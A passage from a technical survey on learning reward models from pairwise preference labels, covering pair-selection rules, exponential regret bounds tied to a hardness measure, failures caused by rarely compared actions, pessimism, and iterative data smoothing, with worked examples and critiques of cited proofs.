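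In the running example, the maximum likelihood estimates give an approximate 95% range of 0.75 to 1.87 for the difference in reward between actions 1 and 3, and 0.02 to 0.81 for actions 2 and 3. The first range is wider, so a rule based on uncertainty about the difference picks 1 and 3. Zhao and Jun's rule picks 2 and 3, whose order is the least certain. This suits their stated aim of ranking all the answers. For simple regret, the order of actions 2 and 3 hardly matters, because action 1 is probably better than both.

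Zhao and Jun analyze a case with d pairs, each depending on its own weight, where one reward difference is a small ε and the rest are 1. A method that always picks the most uncertain pair keeps sampling all d pairs, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get the sign of every difference right. Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of d + 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 1,000 and 110.

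In a test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, the greedy method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. The test used fixed features from a small Gemma model and batches of 50 labels. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly, while picking the pairs with the smallest estimated differences (near-ties) did poorly at first and caught up later. In a simulation where all the near-ties depended on much the same combination of features, picking only near-ties used the labels on that combination and left many easier pairs uncertain.

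### An experiment with 60,000 prompts

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules on a larger scale. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote answers, and most of the rules then chose two of the answers for a language-model judge to compare. The researchers trained a new reward model on each dataset and scored it on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They also used each dataset to fine-tune a language model without a separate reward model, and averaged its scores on four other benchmarks. The starting scores were 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and 0.506 on the four-benchmark average.

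| How the rule picks two answers | Gain, reward model | Gain, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers likely to be good (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for fine-tuned models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair (InfoMax) was no better than choosing at random for reward models and worse for fine-tuning. One likely reason is that InfoMax measures uncertainty in the probability of winning, which varies most when the estimated rewards are close, so it favors pairs that are nearly tied.

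Choosing pairs with a large plausible gap worked much better, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to clearer labels. The result also fits the calculation above, in which a pair with a sizable gap gives the most information about a shared feature. However, their judge scored each answer separately and preferred the one with the higher average, so its labels may lack the randomness that the BTL model assumes. A different rule might work better with human labels.

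### Repeated labels or new pairs

For prompts with unrelated answers, labeling new pairs is usually better than relabeling old ones. Suppose a developer has 300 prompts with two answers each, a true reward difference of 1 in every pair, and money for 300 labels. With one label per prompt, the developer picks the better answer 73% of the time. With three labels on each of 100 prompts, the developer picks the better answer 82% of the time for those prompts and 50% for the other 200, an average of 61%. A second label on a pair doesn't improve the choice, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

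Shared features can reverse this. If there is again a single feature, and the reward differences in the available pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a label on the pair with a difference of 1 gives 2.7 times as much information about the weight as a label on a random new pair. Labeling that same pair repeatedly would then be best. Scheid and colleagues' algorithm repeats pairs in proportion to the shares it computes. In Zhao and Jun's example, only one pair gives information about the smallest weight, so any method has to label it many times.

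Both arguments for repetition assume that the features are correct. If they aren't, a thousand labels on one pair can precisely estimate the preference for that pair but still mislead about other pairs, and the labels won't reveal the error. A neural reward model also has to learn its features, which requires varied examples. Melikidze and colleagues found that random selection worked well for reward models, which they took as a sign that diversity matters. DeltaQwen, which always compared the same two models, produced by far the worst reward model in the table. This is only indirect evidence against repeated labels, since DeltaQwen still used a different pair of answers for every prompt.

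None of these experiments compares labeling the same pairs again with labeling new ones at equal labeling cost. Melikidze and colleagues used one comparison per prompt. In the Anthropic dataset that Zhao and Jun used, each pair has a single fixed label, so asking again would return the same answer.

Repeated labels are still needed to measure how often people disagree about the same two answers. A developer training a reward model on many prompts could therefore spend most of the budget on new pairs and send a small random sample of them to several annotators.

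## How fast errors about the best action disappear

Picking the best action takes far fewer comparisons than estimating its reward precisely. An error in an estimated reward difference causes a wrong choice only if it is large enough to reverse the sign of that difference, and errors that large become rare very quickly as the number of comparisons grows.

### Two actions

Suppose a state has two unrelated actions and the analyst picks whichever won more comparisons. The choice can only be wrong if the better action won half of the n comparisons or fewer, although its true success probability p is above one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent labels strays from its mean, gives

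P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

At a gap of 1, p is 0.731, and 50 comparisons bring this bound down to 0.5%. At a gap of 0.1, p is 0.525, and reaching 0.5% takes about 4,250 comparisons. For a small gap Δ, p − ½ is about Δ/4, so the bound is roughly exp(−nΔ²/8). Dividing a small gap by ten therefore multiplies the comparisons needed by about a hundred.

For a gap of 1, the error in the reward difference and the chance of a wrong choice fall at very different speeds:

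| Comparisons | Standard error of the difference | Hoeffding bound | Exact chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 34% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.002% | 0.00005% |

Going from 50 to 100 comparisons lowers the standard error by less than a third but cuts the chance of a wrong choice by a factor of more than 500. The bound is conservative, since the exact chance already falls to 0.5% after about 27 comparisons. With two actions, simple regret is the reward gap times the chance of a wrong choice, so it falls at the same rate.

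### The hardness H

With more actions, the gaps are only half of the problem. The other half is how well the comparisons tie each action to the best one. Chen and Tan combine the two in a single number, the hardness:

H = max of γ_s(i) / Δ_s(i)², over all states s and all actions i except the best one.

The denominator is the squared gap. The numerator γ_s(i) is the smallest value of Σ u_e²/N_e for the difference between action i and the best action. RL-LOW's weights minimize this same sum. Here N_e is a pair's share of the dataset, so γ doesn't change when the dataset grows and every pair keeps the same share. For unrelated actions, γ is n times the effective resistance between the two actions.

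In the running example, γ is 1.93 for action 2 and 3.50 for action 3. If the true gaps equaled the least squares estimates of 0.905 and 1.304, the ratios would be 2.35 for action 2 and 2.06 for action 3, so H would be 2.35. Action 3 is less well measured, but action 2 is harder to rule out because its reward is closer to the best. The true gaps are unknown, so an analyst can estimate H this way but can't calculate it exactly.

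When annotators compare all pairs in one state equally often, every effective resistance is (A − 1)/n, so

H = (A − 1) / (smallest gap)².

For two actions this is 1/Δ², which matches the Hoeffding calculation. For ten actions with the runner-up 0.1 behind the best, it is 900.

### The exponential upper bound

Chen and Tan prove that if the comparisons determine every reward difference within each state, the expected simple regret of RL-LOW, their count-weighted least squares algorithm, satisfies

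E[R_n] ≤ exp(−n / (C_up H))

for all sufficiently large n. C_up depends only on L, the assumed bound on the rewards. The proof has four steps:

1. RL-LOW picks action i over the best action only if it estimates their difference with the wrong sign or as zero. The regret is therefore at most the sum, over all the other actions, of the gap times the chance of this error, weighted by how often the state comes up.
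2. The estimated difference has a bias, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Once it is below half the gap, a wrong choice requires a random error of at least Δ/2.
3. Clipping keeps success rates away from 0 and 1, where the log-odds curve is steepest. The random error in each pair's log-odds therefore has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance C/n_e, where n_e is the pair's count. The tails of the weighted sum are no heavier than with variance Cγ/n.
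4. The chance that such an error exceeds Δ/2 is at most exp(−nΔ²/(8Cγ)), which is at most exp(−n/(8CH)).

As n grows, the action with the largest γ/Δ² dominates the sum, and a slightly larger constant absorbs the other terms. (The exponent printed in the proof is 16 times larger than the tail bound supports. This changes only the constant.)

### A problem that is easy to confuse with the true one

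An algorithm that ignores the labels and always picks action 1 has no regret when action 1 is best, so a lower bound on regret has to consider at least two problems. Chen and Tan construct a second problem with a different best action, as in their proof for missing comparisons, but here the two problems produce similar rather than identical labels.

The construction takes the action that determines H, whose reward is Δ below the best, and changes the weights θ until its reward is Δ above. This moves the reward difference by 2Δ. Many weight vectors do this, and Chen and Tan choose the one that changes the compared reward differences least. They prove that the smallest possible sum of squared changes, weighted by each pair's share of the comparisons, is

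(2Δ)² / γ = 4/H.

(Their later proof prints 1/(4H) in place of 4/H, which again affects only the constant.)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. For the labels of these two problems, it is at most 8 exp(2L) n/H. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality then implies that the error probabilities on the two problems add up to at least half of exp(−KL divergence). For large n, this gives

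regret on the first problem + regret on the alternative ≥ exp(−n / (C_lo H)).

The upper and lower bounds thus both have n/H in the exponent. No algorithm can replace H with a smaller power of H, such as √H, for every problem.

The theorem covers only problems in which one action is much harder to rule out than all the others. That action's ratio γ/Δ² must exceed every other ratio by some factor. The printed definition sets this factor to at least four, but the proof works only with a factor of at least sixteen. Without this condition, changing θ can affect the other actions too much. The running example, with ratios of 2.35 and 2.06, does not meet the condition. In that example, the smallest change to θ that puts action 2 ahead of action 1 by 0.905 also puts action 3 ahead of action 1 by 0.34. The problems that do meet the condition still include every level of hardness, which is enough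 to show that the dependence on H is unavoidable.

### How large "sufficiently large" is

Chen and Tan call the constants universal but explain in a footnote that they depend on L. For L = 1, their proof gives a C_up of about 140 million, while 1/C_lo is about 59, so the exponents in the two bounds differ by a factor of about eight billion. The proof also requires the bias to be below half the gap. For a single pair with a gap of 1, their bias bound guarantees this only after about 880 million comparisons, although Hoeffding's inequality shows that 50 are plenty.

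Most of this looseness comes from the proof. With L = 1, the slope of the log-odds curve is at most 9.5 within the clipped range, so changing one label moves a pair's log-odds by at most 9.5/n_e. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of many independent labels, then gives about 180 instead of 140 million. With L = 2, it gives about 6,400. The bias still needs a separate argument.

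However, the number of labels needed does depend on L to some extent. If annotators compare each of two good answers only with a terrible one, whose reward is about 2L lower, raising L from 1 to 2 multiplies the labels needed by about 6. The same change multiplies both Chen and Tan's constant and their bias bound by about 1,900.

### What the simulation tests

Chen and Tan simulated two states with ten actions each, where the rewards depend on five shared features. They ran each experiment 200 times and compared RL-LOW with Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic maximum likelihood method, which lowers the estimated rewards of poorly measured actions. RL-LOW had higher regret at small n but lower regret once n exceeded about 150.

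The two states have 90 pairs between them, and Chen and Tan round each pair's count up to a whole number, so any n from 91 to 180 means two comparisons of every pair, or 180 labels in all. Two labels give almost no information about a pair in which the better action wins 51% of the time. The problem is still manageable because the pairs share features, so the 180 labels have to determine only five weights. With two comparisons per pair, every success rate is 0, ½ or 1, and the clipped log-odds are −2L, 0 or 2L. Changing L therefore multiplies all the estimated rewards by the same factor and doesn't change the chosen actions.

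These sample sizes are too small to test the exponential rate. With five features, γ averages 5 over the compared pairs, so after 180 labels a typical estimated difference has a standard error of √(4 × 5/180), or 0.33. The gaps range from 0.05 to 0.45. Chen and Tan compare privacy settings at n = 400, which rounding raises to 450 labels, and the standard error is then 0.21. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, half the smallest gap, would take about 32,000 labels.

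The simulation also compares RL-LOW with only one other method, which is pessimistic. Every pair is compared the same number of times, so pessimism has little to correct. RL-LOW may have done better because of its weights or only because it isn't pessimistic, and there are no results for plain maximum likelihood to help separate the two explanations.

### Every problem or every dataset size

Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret of pessimistic maximum likelihood falls like 1/√n when the data cover the best actions well, and that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate. This is compatible with Chen and Tan's exponential bound, which applies to a fixed problem as n grows, because Zhu and colleagues consider the problem with the largest regret at each n.

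With two actions, regret is small when the gap between their rewards is large, because the analyst rarely chooses wrongly, and also when the gap is tiny, because the wrong action is almost as good. Regret is largest when the gap is about 1.5/√n. The analyst then chooses wrongly 23% of the time, and the regret is about 0.34/√n.

| Comparisons | Regret at a gap of 0.1 | Regret at a gap of 0.01 | Regret at the worst gap |
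|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.0048 | 0.034 (gap 0.15) |
| 1,000 | 0.0057 | 0.0044 | 0.011 (gap 0.048) |
| 10,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.0031 | 0.0034 (gap 0.015) |

Regret at any fixed gap eventually falls exponentially, but at every n some smaller gap still gives a regret of order 1/√n.

Chen and Tan also give a worst-case bound on RL-LOW's expected regret, which is at most a multiple of 1/√n for every n. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee can fail with a probability δ that the analyst chooses. Converting it into a bound on expected regret adds δ, and the best choice of δ gives √(log n / n), slightly worse than 1/√n. Chen and Tan point out that an exponential bound would require δ to be about exp(−n/H), which the analyst can't set without knowing H.

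*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) avoids the conflict by assuming that the same minimum gap holds for every reward function the fitting procedure could return. The regret of maximum likelihood then falls like exp(−cn) at every n, so reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

This condition is very restrictive for linear rewards, although Kang calls such conditions minor. If the weights can change continuously from values that make action A best to values that make action B best, some values in between make two actions tie for best. When the weights can lie anywhere in a ball, the condition therefore holds only if the same action is best for all of them, which leaves nothing to learn about which action is best. The condition is more plausible for a short list of candidate reward functions.

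### Many prompts and margin conditions

H depends on the hardest action in any state, so it summarizes a dataset with many prompts poorly. For example, if 10,000 prompts have two unrelated answers each and the reward gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest gap is about 0.0001, and exponential decay begins only after something like 100 million comparisons per prompt. Average regret is small long before that, because the prompts that take longest to get right are those where a mistake loses the least reward. With m comparisons per prompt, average regret is about 1/m, or 0.01 at m = 100.

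A margin condition describes how common small gaps are. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the best action's chance of beating an alternative is within t of one half in at most a share c t^(α/(1−α)) of the states. With α = ½, this share is proportional to t, as in the example. As α approaches 1, near-ties disappear. Write E for the squared error in the estimated rewards, summed over actions and averaged over states. They prove that

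regret ≤ c₁ E^(1/(3−2α)),

and that without the margin condition the exponent is 1/3. When E is small, a larger exponent gives a better bound.

The exponent of 1/3 is a weak baseline. If an algorithm picks the wrong action, the error in its estimated difference must be at least as large as the loss. This alone bounds the regret by √(2E), with an exponent of ½ and no margin condition. Luo and colleagues' result improves on that only when α is above ½. Their proof treats every large error as if it caused the largest possible loss. Bounding the loss by the error itself gives an exponent of 1/(2 − α), which is better for every α below 1:

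| α | Exponent in the paper | Exponent with the tighter step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 1 |

For deep networks, Luo and colleagues prove that E falls at least as fast as n^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and β measures the smoothness of the true reward function. With ten inputs and β = 2, this is n^(−1/7), so halving the regret bound takes 128 times as many labels even with α close to 1. The decay isn't exponential because the proof uses only the average squared error, whereas Chen and Tan bound how often large errors occur.

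Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 16,384 training comparisons between two actions. They replaced the true success probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the comparisons, and regret rose as this share increased. The random values had no connection to the true rewards, so those labels carried no information about which action was better. The experiment therefore shows that uninformative labels do harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of small gaps.

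### Policies that keep some randomness

Kang contrasts picking the top answer with learning the randomized policy that RLHF usually trains. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(ηr), where r is the answer's reward and a larger η means a weaker penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This policy depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, so errors in the estimated rewards still matter after the top answer is identified correctly.

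The loss from using estimated rewards is the KL divergence between the learned and optimal policies, divided by η. For small errors, this loss is proportional to the squared error in the rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) has a lemma on the closely related error in fitted win probabilities.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* bounds the sum of these squared errors over all n labels by log(M/δ), where M is the number of candidate models and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The average squared error therefore falls like 1/n.

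Suppose two answers start out equally likely, η is 1 and the gap is 1. The learned policy's expected loss is then about 1/(2n), or 0.01 after 50 comparisons and 0.005 after 100. Always taking the answer with the higher estimated reward gives a regret of 0.0003 after 50 comparisons and 0.0000005 after 100. A reward model can therefore be good enough to pick the best of several answers while a policy trained on it still has noticeable errors.

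### When actions lead to new states

Chen and Tan extend the exponential bound to problems in which actions lead to new states with known probabilities. The algorithm calculates how often each policy would visit each state and picks the policy with the highest average estimated reward. The gap in the new hardness is the difference in average reward between a policy and the optimal one. The numerator is the largest γ among the states where the two policies select different actions.

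The proof adds up the error probabilities of all possible policies. With four actions in each of ten states, there are about a million policies. The number of policies is missing from the final bound only because the bound applies to sufficiently large n.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm measures rewards relative to a fixed action in each state. Suppose going left earns 0 and leads to room A, where the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0. Going right earns 0.1 and leads to room B, where the first action earns 0 and the second earns −1. The best plan is to go left and earn 1. But relative to the first action in each room, the rewards are 0 and −1 in both rooms, so the algorithm goes right for the extra 0.1, no matter how many labels it has.

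No other algorithm can solve this from the same labels. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms would make going right the best plan without changing the probability of any label. The theorem therefore needs another condition. It could require that actions don't affect which states come next, or that shared features determine how rewards differ between states. In the second case, the algorithm should use the full fitted rewards instead of the relative ones.

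Comparing whole trajectories from the same starting state avoids the problem, because each label depends on the total reward. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a worst-case rate of 1/√n for such comparisons. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a bound whose leading term is proportional to T²√(C/n), where T is the number of steps and C measures how poorly the recorded trajectories cover the optimal policy's choices. If C stays the same, doubling T quadruples this term, and it takes 16 times as many comparisons to offset the increase.

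## Actions that were rarely compared

Chen and Tan's exponential bound describes what happens as the number of labels for every compared pair grows. Real datasets are finite, and some actions may have only one or two comparisons.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how one rarely compared action can lead an algorithm to choose badly. In its example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare actions 1 and 2 a thousand times, but actions 1 and 3 only once. Action 3 wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If it wins, it has no losses, so maximum likelihood puts its reward infinitely far above action 1's. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate then chooses action 3 and gets a reward of 0 instead of 1. The thousand comparisons of actions 1 and 2 don't help, because they only measure the difference between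 those two actions.

Least squares with clipping also ranks action 3 first. Clipping turns the success rate of 0 into log-odds of −2L, which puts action 3 ahead by 2L. No other chain of comparisons connects the two actions, so weighting by counts can't reduce this label's influence. Adding half a win to each side shrinks the lead to 1.10 but doesn't change the order. A strong enough prior on the rewards can reverse it. With a normal prior centered on zero for each reward, action 1 comes out ahead if the prior's standard deviation is below 0.82.

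The hardness H from the previous section is 1,001 for this dataset, so n/H is only 1. Reducing the chance of a wrong choice to 0.5% takes about 27 comparisons of actions 1 and 3. If their share stays at one in 1,001, the dataset needs about 27,000 labels in all. Comparing the same pair 26 more times would require far fewer labels, but an offline algorithm can't collect new ones.

### One comparison, however large the dataset

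Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem based on the example. For every n above 500, they construct a three-action problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, maximum likelihood has an arbitrarily large average cross-entropy loss on new labels drawn in the same way. Each of the n comparisons is between actions 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and between actions 1 and 2 otherwise, so the expected number between 1 and 3 is always one. Exactly one occurs about 37% of the time, and action 3 wins that comparison 27% of the time, so both happen with probability about 0.10. When they do, the simple regret is 1.

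The same paper proves that maximum likelihood converges to the true rewards when the proportions stay fixed. The two results are compatible because the construction uses different proportions for each n. Zhu and colleagues argue that the construction represents datasets with very uneven counts and about as many unknown rewards as labels. The risk also grows with the number of rare actions. If annotators compare each of ten inferior actions with action 1 once, and each has a reward 1 lower, at least one of them beats action 1 96% of the time.

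The loss can be arbitrarily large because the estimate is infinite. Adding half a win to each side would make the estimate finite, and the error in it for action 3 would then add only 0.0005 to the average loss at n = 1,000, but the algorithm would still choose action 3. A low loss on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked action is good.

In their 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues give a similar failure for linear rewards. Four actions have two relevant features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1:

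| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare actions 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the n entries, and actions 2 and 3 in the remaining one. The n − 1 labels determine the estimated weight of the second feature, while the estimated weight of the first depends on the single remaining label. That label favors the worse action 27% of the time, which makes the first feature's estimated weight positive. Since actions 1 and 4 differ only in the first feature, action 1 then ranks above action 4, the true best, and choosing it gives a regret of 1. By the theorem, the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. For large n, it is at least 0.27.

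In this example, the wrongly chosen action can be the one that annotators compared most often. When actions share features, the reliability of an action's estimated reward depends on how many labels provide information about the features that distinguish it from the other actions, so the number of times the action itself was compared doesn't show how reliable the estimate is.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic algorithm ranks actions by a cautious estimate of their rewards. For unrelated actions in one state, the method in the 2023 paper amounts to choosing a reference action b and giving each action a the score

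score(a) = r̂(a) − r̂(b) − κ √R(a,b).

Here r̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, and R(a,b) is the effective resistance between actions a and b, computed from the Laplacian of the comparison counts. The multiplier κ contains the constants from the error bound for maximum likelihood. With linear rewards, the reference is a feature vector v, and (φ(a) − v)ᵀV⁻¹(φ(a) − v) replaces R(a,b). The score is a lower confidence bound on how much better a is than b, so with high probability the chosen action is at least as good as the reference.

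In the 1,000-to-1 example with action 1 as the reference, the penalty is 0.03κ for action 2 and κ for action 3. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, action 3's reward can exceed action 1's by at most 2, so the algorithm chooses action 1 whenever κ is above 2.

The proof of the guarantee splits the regret into three parts:

1. The true value of the best action minus its score.
2. The score of the best action minus the score of the chosen action. This is never positive, because the algorithm picks the highest score.
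3. The score of the chosen action minus its true value. This is not positive either, as long as the confidence bounds hold.

Only the first part can contribute to the regret, and it is at most 2κ√R(best, b), so the resistance of the other actions doesn't appear in the bound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as a general property of lower confidence bounds, whose guarantee depends only on how far the algorithm underestimates the best policy. The greedy choice, which picks the action with the highest plain estimate, needs accurate estimates for every action it might pick.

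The guarantee requires a known bound on the rewards, because subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite estimate leaves it infinite. It also requires enough data on the best action. Even many comparisons of that action are not enough if they are all with one other action and only one labeled comparison connects that pair to the reference.

If the rarely compared action is the best one, pessimism rejects it. Suppose the rewards in the example are 0, 0 and 1 instead of 1, 0 and 0, with the same counts:

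| Method | Expected regret, action 3 bad | Expected regret, action 3 best |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pessimistic choice | 0 | 1 |

Pessimism therefore relies on the data covering a good action well. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2021 result on ordinary bandits, where the data contain rewards instead of comparisons. Over all problems, including those with little data on the best action, the greedy choice has the same optimal worst-case rate as pessimistic rules. Pessimism has an advantage only when the comparison is restricted to problems where the data cover the best action well. That restriction is often reasonable for language models, because their usual answers are at least acceptable and their rare answers are numerous.

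The size of the penalty also affects which action the algorithm chooses. The reference in the running example is action 2, because annotators compared it most. Action 1 leads it by 0.90. With the constant C set to 1, rewards bounded by 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theoretical penalty on action 1 is 2.2, so the algorithm keeps action 2. A penalty of two standard errors is only 0.43, so the algorithm correctly switches to action 1. In practice, standard errors are probably the better starting point for setting the penalty.

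Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. The formula in the 2024 paper uses no reference. It penalizes each action by the square root of its diagonal entry in (L + εI)⁻¹, divided by √n, where L is the Laplacian divided by n and ε is a small constant. When ε is very small, the penalties are nearly equal, so pessimism has almost no effect on which action is chosen. In the 1,000-to-1 example with ε equal to one millionth, every penalty is about 18, and action 3's penalty exceeds action 1's by only 0.009. With action 1 as the reference and κ = 1, the difference is 1.

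Pessimism is also hard to apply to neural reward models, because their error bounds are unknown and their rewards may be unbounded. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) adds that a pessimistic algorithm has to average over the distribution of prompts and know how well the data cover each candidate policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy close to answers that the data cover.

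### Stopping after one gradient step

The developers of InstructGPT found that their reward model's loss on test data could get worse after one epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early might help, using a single gradient step from equal rewards. When the rewards are equal, the predicted probability for every pair is one half, so the slope of the log-likelihood for action i is

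Σ_j n(i,j) [B(i,j) − ½] = (wins − losses) / 2.

One step therefore ranks actions by wins minus losses. In the 1,000-to-1 example, if action 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with action 2 but loses its only comparison with action 3, the scores of actions 1, 2 and 3 are 461, −462 and 1. Action 1 still ranks first because action 3's one lucky win adds only one point to its score.

The same property favors actions that annotators compared often. Suppose action A beats C in 45 of 50 comparisons, and B beats C in 600 of 1,000. A scores 45 − 5 = 40 and B scores 600 − 400 = 200, so one training step ranks B first. Under the BTL model, however, A's estimated reward is 1.79 higher than B's, with a standard error of 0.48 for the difference. More training would correct the order, since the maximum likelihood estimates are finite here.

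Early stopping doesn't help in the four-action example either. After one step, the weight of the first feature still has the sign that the single label gives it. Action 1 still ranks above action 4, though by a smaller margin.

A rarely compared action also gets a score near zero, which can help its ranking. For example, the well-measured actions may all have lost more often than they won because annotators mostly compared them with one excellent action that is no longer available. A new action with one win would then rank first.

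### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues propose a method that changes the labels during training. Each round has two steps. The algorithm first takes a gradient step of size α on the rewards, using the current labels. It then moves each label y part of the way towards the predicted probability p:

y ← (1 − β) y + β p.

The rewards of a pair of actions change at a rate proportional to α times the pair's share of the data, while every label changes at the same rate β. With suitable step sizes, the difference between the rewards of a frequently compared pair reaches the observed log-odds before the pair's labels change much. If a pair is rarely compared, its labels move close to the model's initial prediction of one half before its rewards have changed much, so the estimated difference between the rewards stays small.

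Zhu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's only resting point is where all the rewards are equal. If so, running it for too long would erase everything it had learned, so the user would have to stop it at the right time. They report a second version that gives less weight to comparisons whose outcomes are uncertain under the model. This version has the true rewards among its resting points but performed worse in preliminary experiments.

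However, the proof doesn't match the printed algorithm. The paper's equations label each win of action a over action b as y and each win of b over a as 1 − y, with the same y in both. The printed update moves both labels towards the same predicted probability. Once every label equals its prediction, neither step changes anything, whatever the rewards are, so the point where a run ends depends on the ratio of β to α.

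For example, suppose action 1 beats action 2 in 43 of 59 comparisons and loses its only comparison with action 3. In the limit of small steps, with β a tenth of α as in the bandit test below, the printed algorithm converges to a reward for action 1 that is 0.77 higher than action 2's and 0.25 higher than action 3's. Maximum likelihood puts these differences at 0.99 and minus infinity. A much smaller β gives results close to maximum likelihood, and a much larger one leaves all the rewards nearly equal. So the method can correct the error, but the user has to choose how much to trust rare labels, as when choosing the width of a prior.

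The bandit test used the hard example with 60 labels and either 10 or 20 actions. The step sizes were 0.01 for the rewards and 0.001 for the labels. During training, the loss on new comparisons rose under maximum likelihood but kept falling under iterative data smoothing. When the researchers weakened the penalty for leaving the starting policy, only the policy trained with data smoothing approached the best reward.

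Pessimistic maximum likelihood also failed in this test. Zhu and colleagues think this might be because they didn't bound the rewards. The missing reference may have contributed. They ran only one random seed and acknowledge that the results depend heavily on which labels are drawn, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

In their neural network tests, the researchers used prompts and answers from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true rewards and generated new labels from them with the BTL formula. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while test loss kept falling with data smoothing. The researchers then trained policies on the best version of each reward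 model. The true reward started to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with data smoothing. On a second dataset of text summaries, the reward models differed little in test accuracy, but the policies still differed noticeably.

This comparison is fairer than the bandit test because the ordinary reward models were also stopped early. But β was 0.7, so only 9% of each original label remained after two epochs, whereas the theory requires labels that barely change while the rewards of common pairs settle. The improvement in the neural tests may therefore come from training on softer labels rather than from special treatment of rare actions.

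### When greedy estimates are enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) seems to contradict the case for pessimism. It proves that plain maximum likelihood estimates are sufficient when the goal includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under this penalty can't raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(η), where a larger η again means a weaker penalty.

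This cap limits the damage when an action is rare in the data because the starting model seldom produces it. With η = 1 and an original probability of 0.0005, a wrong estimate can raise the probability of action 3 to at most 0.0014. The protection is weaker if the starting model produces all three actions equally often. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, an unlucky label then makes the estimates about 1, 0 and 1. The learned policy takes action 3 with probability 0.42 instead of 0.21, and its regularized loss is 0.11.

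The theorem for existing data says that the policy is within ε of the best regularized value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

n ≥ 6η exp(2η + 1) C log(M/δ) / ε.

M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures how well the data cover the starting model's answers. It compares how often the starting model would produce each pair of actions with how often those actions appear in the first and second positions in the dataset. In the 1,000-to-1 dataset, action 3 appears in only one position, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

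The number of labels also rises quickly as the penalty weakens:

| η | 6η exp(2η + 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
| 5 | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 79 billion |

The paper's experiments don't test this theorem directly. They used six actions and η = 1, with new comparisons collected during training. Greedy estimates performed about as well as optimistic ones, which add a bonus for uncertainty, but accumulated slightly more regret.

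Liu gives an example in which greedy estimates fail when the penalty is weak. The starting policy takes one main action half the time and divides the other half among many rare actions. The main action leads to a good outcome 75% of the time, and each rare action does so 50% of the time. The number of rare actions grows with the dataset, so each appears about once on average. Some have a perfect record by luck, and the greedy estimates rank them above the main action. The resulting policy takes these actions at least half the time and loses at least 9% of the value of the good outcome on average, however large the dataset. The loss of Liu's pessimistic algorithm goes to zero as the dataset grows.

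Liu's data contain observed rewards, not comparisons, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to preference data. The theorem also requires a very weak penalty, equivalent to η of at least 35 on the scale above. At that value, the guarantee for greedy estimates would hold only with more than 10³² labels, so the two theorems are consistent. Liu doesn't know whether pessimism is necessary under a strong penalty. In one of Liu's simulations, where the important actions had plenty of data, the greedy method lost less than both pessimistic versions.

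### How many labels real datasets hold

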